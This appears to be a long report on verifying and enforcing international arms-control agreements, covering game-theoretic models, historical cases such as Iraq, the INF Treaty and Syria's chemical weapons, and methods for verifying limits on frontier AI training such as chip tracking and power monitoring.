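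Here *G* is how much better off B would be with the new arms than under punishment. The expression in brackets is the chance that A learns of the breach, either because B succeeds and is visibly stronger or because B fails and A detects the attempt. Suppose, with invented values, that *S* = 5, *λ* = 0.2, *G* = 20 and *k* = 1. Cheating is worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 to B, and B can expect to lose 5 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ), or 1 + 4*τ. B complies only if *τ* is at least 0.5. If the weapon is more valuable and *G* is 24, the minimum rises to 0.7.

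The faster a member could build a weapon, and the more that weapon would change the balance of power, the more closely the others have to monitor that member. A limit of a hundred nuclear warheads therefore needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

If outside observation reaches the minimum, the two states can agree without inspections. If it falls short, B has to let monitors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring had no military side effects, the states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. With enough access, A would notice any arming at once and could respond exactly as it would have without an agreement.

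This result is somewhat too optimistic for a coalition that stops its own members' work. A state that has disbanded its weapons teams would respond more slowly than one that never joined, so even perfect monitoring would not fully protect it.

Inspection has side effects that limit how much monitoring an agreement can include. Suppose that A's inspectors pick up information about targets, so that A could expect 40 + 20*τ* from attacking, where *τ* is the level of monitoring. Suppose also that B could get 45 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If everything at stake is worth 100, an agreement can satisfy both only when 40 + 20*τ* + 45 is no more than 100, so *τ* can be at most 0.75. Since the earlier minimum was 0.5, any level of monitoring between 0.5 and 0.75 would work.

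If inspectors instead learn twice as much of military value, attacking is worth 40 + 40*τ*, and the maximum safe level of inspection falls to 0.375. B would cheat at any level below 0.5, and A would do better by attacking than by keeping its word at any level above 0.375. No level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, so the two states sign nothing, even though both would gain from an agreement that each could trust.

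### What the inspectors might have learned

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the superpowers and the great powers between the world wars. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq was giving up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The United States could not tell from outside whether Iraq was complying. Its intelligence agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war, and important parts of the weapons programmes stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

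Meanwhile the United States was helping Saddam's domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security. Most senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding something.

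Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence supports their claim about Iraq's motives better than their claim about the war. By their own account, the United States spent years trying to overthrow Saddam, so proof that he had disarmed might not have satisfied it.

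Between the world wars, the powers limited battleships because spies and newspapers could keep track of them. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage could escape notice but expected to hear of any large one. Land and air forces were harder to monitor, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Allied supervisors in defeated Germany had shown that close inspection could overcome this difficulty, and France insisted that any general agreement include it.

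Britain refused inspection because inspectors would have discovered how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried especially that France, which was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, might stop believing in that promise. Inspection can therefore expose a state's weaknesses, which it may want to hide even from its friends.

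As early as 1951, a CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets fewer chances to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants working on stealth and radar.

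The second round produced a narrower scheme, in which inspectors would have access to a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides settled on inspections that might miss some breaches but were safe enough to accept, and the INF Treaty followed.

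According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but three settings can't show how often the trade-off decided the outcome elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could ease the trade-off with better sensors or by handing inspection to a neutral body that reports only whether a member complies. The Iraqi case shows why this may not reassure a state that expects its enemies to infiltrate the neutral body.

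### Telling weapons from civilian products

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace this to two features of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one. It depends on how the two versions look, how they are made, where they are deployed, and how quickly one could be converted into the other. Members need more inspection when distinguishability is low. The second feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. As integration increases, inspectors are likely to see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

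Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. They split some into periods as the technology changed, giving 29 episodes. The table shows what the theory predicts for each combination and in how many episodes states had limits of some kind.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Few obstacles. Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites. *Limits in 2 of 2* | Intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate. Nuclear and chemical technology. *Limits in 3 of 6* |
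| **Wide use** | Observation from outside, or restricted inspection. Warships, aircraft, tanks. *Limits in 16 of 16* | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements. Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970. *Limits in 1 of 5* |

Limits on a technology can become harder to verify as the technology develops, as happened with satellites. In 1967, when each satellite did one job, states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites were supporting both commerce and ordinary military operations. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify and that the inspections it would require would put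 other secrets at unacceptable risk.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors who visit them learn little about either. West Germany worried in 1967 that inspections under the proposed Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the Soviets steal commercial secrets. It also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

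Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. The dead zone differs strikingly from the rest, but they rated the episodes themselves, and five episodes is a small sample. The 29 also include limits that victors imposed on defeated countries.

It is also sometimes hard to separate the causes of an agreement's success. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in the mid-1960s, but SALT I succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch pads. A decade later, the missiles sat in silos and the launchers had become larger and visibly different. Both changes happened in the same years, and either would have made compliance easier to see.

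### Germs and nerve agents

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban an entire class of weapons whose ingredients have peaceful uses, but they differ greatly in how members check compliance. The staff and budget figures below are approximate.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **In force since** | 1975 | 1997 |
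| **Members** | Nearly 190 | 193 |
| **Permanent staff** | About 4 | About 500 |
| **Yearly budget** | $2 million | €80 million |
| **Reporting** | A yearly form that roughly half the members file | Compulsory declarations of weapons, factories and listed chemicals |
| **Routine inspection** | None | Constant presence during weapons destruction; about 240 visits to industry in a normal year |
| **Destruction that inspectors confirmed** | None | 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents |

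The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same fermenter can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, so whether its owner is in breach depends largely on what the owner intends. Members had nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use, but nobody checked whether they did. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspected member may have a veto.

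The Soviet Union helped draft this convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether this was true. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the breach in 1992.

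Members then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would endanger biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, it was claiming that any inspection thorough enough to be useful would be more than it could safely accept.

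Under the chemical convention, members must declare their weapons and the factories that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) count the declared weapons and watch their destruction. They also visit civilian plants, where the host may cover sensitive equipment if it shows in another way that it complies. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse, though no member has ever used this power.

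The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons, at an army depot in Kentucky, by July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The American programme took 33 years and cost about $40 billion for about 28,000 tonnes. By comparison, 25 years of OPCW budgets at today's level would come to €2 billion. Inspection was a small part of the cost, as Coe and Vaynman assume in their model. However, the weapons destroyed were only those that members declared, and Syria kept and used chemical weapons after it joined the convention.

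Vaynman and Volpe's two features don't fully explain why chemical inspection succeeded and biological inspection never began. They score both technologies the same way, as having narrow military use and wide civilian use that are hard to tell apart, yet they put modern biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. Quantity probably accounts for much of the difference. Armies need chemical agents by the tonne, and producing and storing that much requires large plants and storage sites that inspectors can visit. A laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a tiny sample on demand, so there may be no stockpile to count. Chemical companies also helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention by pressing for inspection rules that would protect their trade secrets.

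### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect compliance with limits on AI to be hard to verify. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, and AI is spreading through so many weapons and products that examining one system could reveal information about others. They advise governments to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they build, though members could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

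Coe and Vaynman's argument is about AI as military software. Many proposals for limiting frontier AI would instead cap training compute for civilian and military developers alike. Inspectors would then have to find out whether anybody was carrying out a large training run, but not whether a model was military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, who could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to avoid having to tell trucks from troop carriers. Nobody would have accepted such a ban. A cap on the largest training runs would require a much smaller sacrifice, but members would still give up the civilian benefits of the models they did not train.

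A cap of this kind makes breaches easier to distinguish, but AI remains just as integrated as before. Data centres would still hold customers' records and companies' most valuable code, and some would still do military work. Large-scale training would resemble warships and aircraft, for which states have relied on outside observation or restricted inspections. Research that needs only a few chips would remain in the dead zone.

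*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence about computing on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance, but warn that the same tools could concentrate power.

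Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that the great majority of technical verification methods need years of research before they are ready, but point out that physical access can often replace them. A coalition formed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors inside data centres, where the trade-off between transparency and security is at its worst. Better instruments could later reduce the access that inspectors need.

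### Chips and data centres

AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. They consider this feasible today, leaving aside legal and political resistance.

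Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Fewer chips have been traced to a particular building. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers about three million, or 15%, but Epoch looked only for the largest sites and used only public information. Governments with inspectors and intelligence services should be able to trace more.

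Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and might fail for smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would supplement satellite images with readings of heat, power and network traffic. Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can use existing technology to count its chips and install cameras that would show any chips being moved. Members could be confident about the largest declared sites, fairly confident about the ownership of most chips, and much less sure that they had found every smaller site.

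### Training runs

Inspectors who have found a data centre must still work out what its chips are doing. One method is to account for the chips' time, much as an auditor accounts for money. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator's records explain 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm these records by rerunning a sample of the work, at most 200,000 remain unexplained. The inspectors can compare that remainder with what a forbidden training run would need. Scher and Thiergart caution that rerunning the work requires a computing centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which would be hard to arrange.

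Measuring power use is a less intrusive check. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a current probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier used only the current to tell training from both inference (ordinary use of a model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The step in which training updates the model was especially clear in the recordings.

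Most chips that inspectors check will not have been used for forbidden training, so even a classifier that is right 97% of the time could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors take 10,000 readings, of which 100 come from forbidden training, and the classifier is right 97% of the time in both groups. It will flag 97 of the readings from forbidden training and 297 of the others, so about three in four alarms will be false. A single alarm would therefore justify a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. Repeated readings would help if the errors were independent. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that there are no false alarms, and they note that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as false alarms grow more common, since a member might be punished despite complying.

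Even so, such readings have the same attraction as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. They indicate what kind of work a chip is doing without handing over the model or the data. Other researchers are extending the method:

- *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) moves from one chip to a whole building. The detector looks for the repeating rhythm of a training run in the total power draw and follows it as it drifts. So far the evidence comes from simulated power records.
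- *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that chips already produce about themselves, which would avoid the need for a separate probe.
- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a chip is doing the work that its operator has declared.

Verifying a limit on training depends on training continuing to look different from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that monitors can tell them apart today but that the difference may shrink. Developers also make finished models more capable by letting them compute for longer on each question, so a limit on training alone would restrain less of what makes a system dangerous, even if members could verify it perfectly.

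### Researchers

Better methods can make a model more capable without more chips, so some proposals would restrict research too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI, with a range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft treaty, lists 28 measures for checking on such research, but acknowledges that five are not verification in the usual sense.

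Scher puts most trust in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. A whistleblower can reveal that a project exists, which a meter on a known chip cannot do. Members could offer rewards, as the American financial regulator does, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare their work, Scher favours software that checks their code for forbidden methods and reports only whether it found any, so inspectors need not see the code. Members could also station auditors inside these companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

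Baker and colleagues think members would need little preparation to use whistleblowers and interviews, but say it is unclear how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Insiders have exposed what outside observers missed, both in Iraq and in the Soviet biological programme, but the Soviet programme had run for some fifteen years and employed tens of thousands of people before Pasechnik, an insider, defected.

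Small experiments are the hardest to observe. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations in two leading language models took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them at scale, which makes their work easier to detect.

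Scher also expects that AI systems may be doing much or even all of this research by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors could watch those systems on declared chips, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. However, a secret project would need few human staff, so few people could defect.

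## What happens when a member breaks the agreement?

Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The other members of a coalition have to impose those consequences themselves, by resuming the race to develop the technology, cutting off trade or using force. A member has most reason to fear these penalties if it expects to deal with the others for years to come.

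### Punishment through repeated play

Racing is always the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma if two states play only once. If they play repeatedly, a state that cheats now will face the other's response later and may lose more than it gained.

Suppose a member gets *T* in each period while it cheats and the others comply, *R* when all show restraint, and *P* when all race. The member gives the next period a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1, relative to this one. Leaders who are impatient, or who doubt that the contest will last, have a low *d*. Suppose also that the others need *k* periods to detect a breach and then race permanently.

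A member that complies gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good when

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the earlier payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The slower the detection, the more members have to care about the future:

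| Periods before detection (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

At *d* = 0.8, for example, the agreement survives a lag of three periods but not four.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for a game in continuous time and adds that unequal terms are harder to enforce. If an agreement gives A 3.5 and B 2.5 instead of 3 each, B needs a *d* of at least 0.63 even when detection takes only one period. States that care a great deal about the future are easier to hold to an agreement, but Fearon finds that they also bargain longer before signing one, because they expect to live with the terms for a long time.

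The severity of the punishment matters too. Iklé thought that a response that only restored the military balance that would have existed without an agreement was a weak deterrent, since a cheat would gain if it escaped detection and might lose nothing if it was caught. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé wanted the injured states to show they would accept heavier defence spending and a faster arms race. If measures like these lower the cheat's payoff from 1 to −1, the lowest workable *d* for a four-period lag falls from 0.84 to 0.76.

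Punishment also hurts those who carry it out. In the example, a return to racing cuts the other members' own payoff from 3 to 1, so they will be tempted to overlook a breach and save what is left of the agreement. In a large coalition, each member can also free-ride by leaving the punishment to others. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear breach, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. A government that would rather not act can always dispute the evidence. Washington had made this easier by accusing the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia without convincing many of its own allies.

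### When the cheat gets too far ahead

The condition above assumes that the other members can still punish a breach when they find it. Some technologies might give a member that cheats successfully such a large lead that the others could no longer punish it.

Suppose a breach pays 5 in the first period. After that, with probability *s*, the cheat has an unassailable lead worth *L* in every later period. Otherwise the others catch it and race for good. Complying is then at least as good when

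*R* ≥ (1 − *d*)*T* + *d*[*sL* + (1 − *s*)*P*]

If *L* is 5 and the chance of escape is 25%, *d* has to be at least 0.67 instead of 0.50. Once the chance of escape reaches 50%, no *d* below 1 is high enough. If the lead is worth 10 a period, the agreement fails at any *d* once the chance of escape reaches about 22%. Above these thresholds, more patience doesn't help, because a patient member also puts more value on a permanent lead.

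Members have to detect a breach and respond before the violator's lead becomes decisive. When countries have large nuclear arsenals, there is plenty of time, because a few hidden warheads make little difference. Hunter Ash argues that superintelligence leaves no gap between building and use. If he is right, members would have to respond while a rival was still preparing to build it.

Acting early is also risky. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that has imperfect intelligence about a rival's nuclear programme. Without an agreement, the state waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. Both the programme's progress and its discovery depend partly on chance, so the rival sometimes gets the bomb unexpectedly, and the state sometimes starts a war by mistake.

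### Do most breaches need punishing?

Fearon points out that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over an agreement they don't think they can enforce. Most existing treaties are therefore ones that looked enforceable, which makes the compliance record hard to interpret. In the 1990s, two groups of scholars interpreted it in opposite ways.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought punishment was mostly irrelevant to whether states keep their treaties. *On Compliance* (1993) assumes that states tend to keep them. Officials follow established rules because weighing the pros and cons every time would waste effort. Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign, and most feel some obligation to obey the law. The Chayeses admit that nobody can prove this tendency with statistics, but they defend their assumption as a more useful starting point than assuming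 that states break their word whenever they would benefit.

On their account, most apparent breaches have one of three innocent causes. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or administrative capacity to comply, or the economic and social changes the treaty requires may take time. They recommend clearer rules, technical help, openness and discussion. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

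The Chayeses' best evidence from arms control is that almost all the Soviet breaches Washington alleged each year were open to honest dispute. The exception was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country, and this one was some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Yet they also say that building a forbidden missile defence would have provoked a hostile American reaction across the board. A government that complied because it feared this reaction would be responding to a threat of punishment, even if the treaty did not mention it.

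Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but think this shows little about whether enforcement is needed. States may comply without enforcement because they sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less and switches to easier pieces. The orchestra may make no more mistakes than before, but this doesn't show that rehearsal is useless.

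Downs and colleagues define the *depth* of cooperation as how far a treaty makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts raise the temptation to cheat faster than the benefit of cooperating, so even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Most arms treaties look shallow by this standard. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified, would have let nuclear arsenals grow by 50% to 70%.

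Both sides expect high compliance, so observing it cannot settle the dispute. Cases where the rules changed but the goal did not are more informative. Between 1954 and 1978, a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and they discharged many times the legal amount. A new agreement then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The Chayeses' side can credit transparency, because a missing tank is much easier to see than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues credit enforcement, because ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Transparency and enforcement increased at the same time, so the case shows that the combination works but not which part did more.

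Later research tends to support Downs and colleagues. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) pooled the results of 224 studies. It found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended, and that enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make other treaties, including security treaties, more effective. If compliance is high but effects are small, many treaties probably require little of their members. However, the review also found that successful treaties worked mainly through socialisation and shared norms, as the Chayeses would expect. None of the Chayeses' three innocent causes explains non-compliance with the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, a treaty on air pollution. Its wording was clear, its members had enough time, and states with greater political capacity complied no better than the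 rest.

Political scientists have also tried to separate the effect of signing a treaty from the reasons for signing it. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised the problem using an optional commitment for International Monetary Fund members. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still change their behavior. That is plausible, but it gives little reason to expect compliance with limits that no member would have observed without the treaty.

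Dodge (2026) takes a third, harsher view in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. She contends that America's adversaries ignore limits whenever they become inconvenient, while the United States observes even the "spirit" of an agreement. Dodge writes for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank whose co-founder describes American arms control as a near-consistent failure in the paper's foreword.

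### Four broken agreements

We can test all three views against the INF Treaty, the chemical weapons ban in Syria, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in Iraq and Iran. These cases show how members behaved when deliberate cheating happened, but not how common it is, since they are famous for serious breaches.

| | Who judged the breach | Time from breach to judgement | What members did | Did it work? |
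|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INF Treaty** | The United States, later with NATO's support | About 6 years (2008 to 2014) | Talks, minor sanctions, American withdrawal | No. Russia kept its missile |
| **Syria** | Investigators from the UN and the OPCW | 28 months (April 2014 to August 2016) | Air strikes, loss of voting rights | Partly. Declared stocks went, but attacks continued |
| **Iraq** | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 9 years (early 1980s to 1991) | Forced inspection, sanctions, invasion | The programme ended, but the United States did not believe it |
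| **Iran** | The IAEA board | About 20 years (mid-1980s to 2005) | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, air strikes in 2025 | For a few years, under the deal |

### Russia's missile

The INF Treaty worked at first, and by June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. This seems to contradict Downs and colleagues' argument that deep agreements need penalties, because the treaty was deep and had none. They reply that it may have been shallower than it looked, since the Soviet government that had wanted the missiles was about to disappear. Later events support them. By 2007 the incentive to cheat had returned, and Russian leaders were complaining that China and other neighbours could have such missiles while Russia could not.

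Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, as early as 2008. They say Russia first flew it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a missile that the treaty banned. If this account is right, Russia deliberately used the ambiguity of these tests to cheat.

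The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in July 2014. The treaty's commission could only discuss the complaint, and neither government could overrule the other. Russia denied the charge and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violations, including missile defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. Washington imposed sanctions on two Russian companies in 2017. NATO endorsed the American accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

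The treaty ended eleven years after the first suspected test. With periods of one year and the payoffs used above, Russia would have needed a *d* of at least 0.94 for restraint to be worthwhile. Even that threshold applies only if Russia still preferred joint restraint to joint racing. Once a member would rather have no agreement, *R* is no larger than *P*, and threatening to end the agreement does not deter violations. The United States responded with restoration in Iklé's sense, which released Russia from a limit it no longer wanted.

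The Krasnoyarsk radar shows that a different response can work. Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that the United States did not leave the ABM Treaty over the breach, and that it negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute was still open. But it said it would not conclude START I until the Soviets dealt with the radar, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. Washington could withhold a treaty the Soviets wanted, whereas it had nothing comparable to offer or withhold in the dispute over the 9M729.

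### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other members then gave the kind of technical help the Chayeses recommend, shipping the chemicals out during a civil war and destroying the most dangerous ones, many of them aboard an American vessel.

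But Syria had not declared everything. Over the next decade, OPCW experts raised 26 problems with its declaration and resolved only seven, despite offering the patient consultation that the managerial approach prescribes. Syrian forces also began dropping chlorine on towns in April 2014. Chlorine is an industrial chemical that any member may own, but the treaty plainly forbids using it as a weapon, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity can explain the attacks.

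The OPCW confirmed the use of chlorine within months, but it had no mandate then to identify who was responsible. A joint investigation with the UN blamed Syrian forces in August 2016, and a year later blamed them for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed sanctions and then the renewal of the investigation.

The United States acted much faster on its own. Three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, it fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. The strike did not deter an attack on Douma a year later, which killed 43 people. The OPCW eventually attributed that attack to the Syrian air force. The United States, Britain and France launched strikes within a week of it. Investigators have confirmed no attack of that size since, though by then the government was winning the war by conventional means and had less use for gas.

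The OPCW's members got around the Russian veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks, they suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspectors gained full cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and they now suspect that more than 100 sites need checking. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's breach did not set off a wave of chemical attacks by other members. This is some evidence that the ban is strong elsewhere, but most members had no wish to use such weapons anyway.

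### Iraq's secret enrichment

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by trying to enrich uranium in secret. IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites about twice a year and reported nothing wrong, though some of the secret work took place at one of those sites.

Iraq's breach came to light only because it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The UN Security Council then made inspection a condition of the ceasefire, and in July 1991 the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors demolished buildings and equipment, and by early 1994 they had removed the last uranium suitable for a bomb. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

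Enforcement therefore disarmed Iraq, but it took a war and sanctions that caused great hardship among civilians. The governments enforcing the agreement were much worse at recognising when they had succeeded. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, so Iraq faced sanctions whether or not it cooperated. The threat of permanent punishment can deter a member from cheating, but it gives a member that has already cheated no reason to comply again. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

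### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran, which joined the NPT in 1970, hid its enrichment work from the mid-1980s until an exile group exposed two of its sites in August 2002. The IAEA's board declared it in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Over the next seven years Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000. Sanctions roughly halved its oil exports in the same period but did not stop the programme. They did allow the countries negotiating with Iran to offer sanctions relief in return for limits on the programme.

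Under the July 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and in exchange sanctions were lifted. Under an unusual penalty clause known as snapback, any remaining party could lodge a complaint, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that a veto, which normally protects the accused, could only bring the sanctions back. Egel and Vaynman see such clauses as an advance on older treaties, whose main penalty was to end the agreement.

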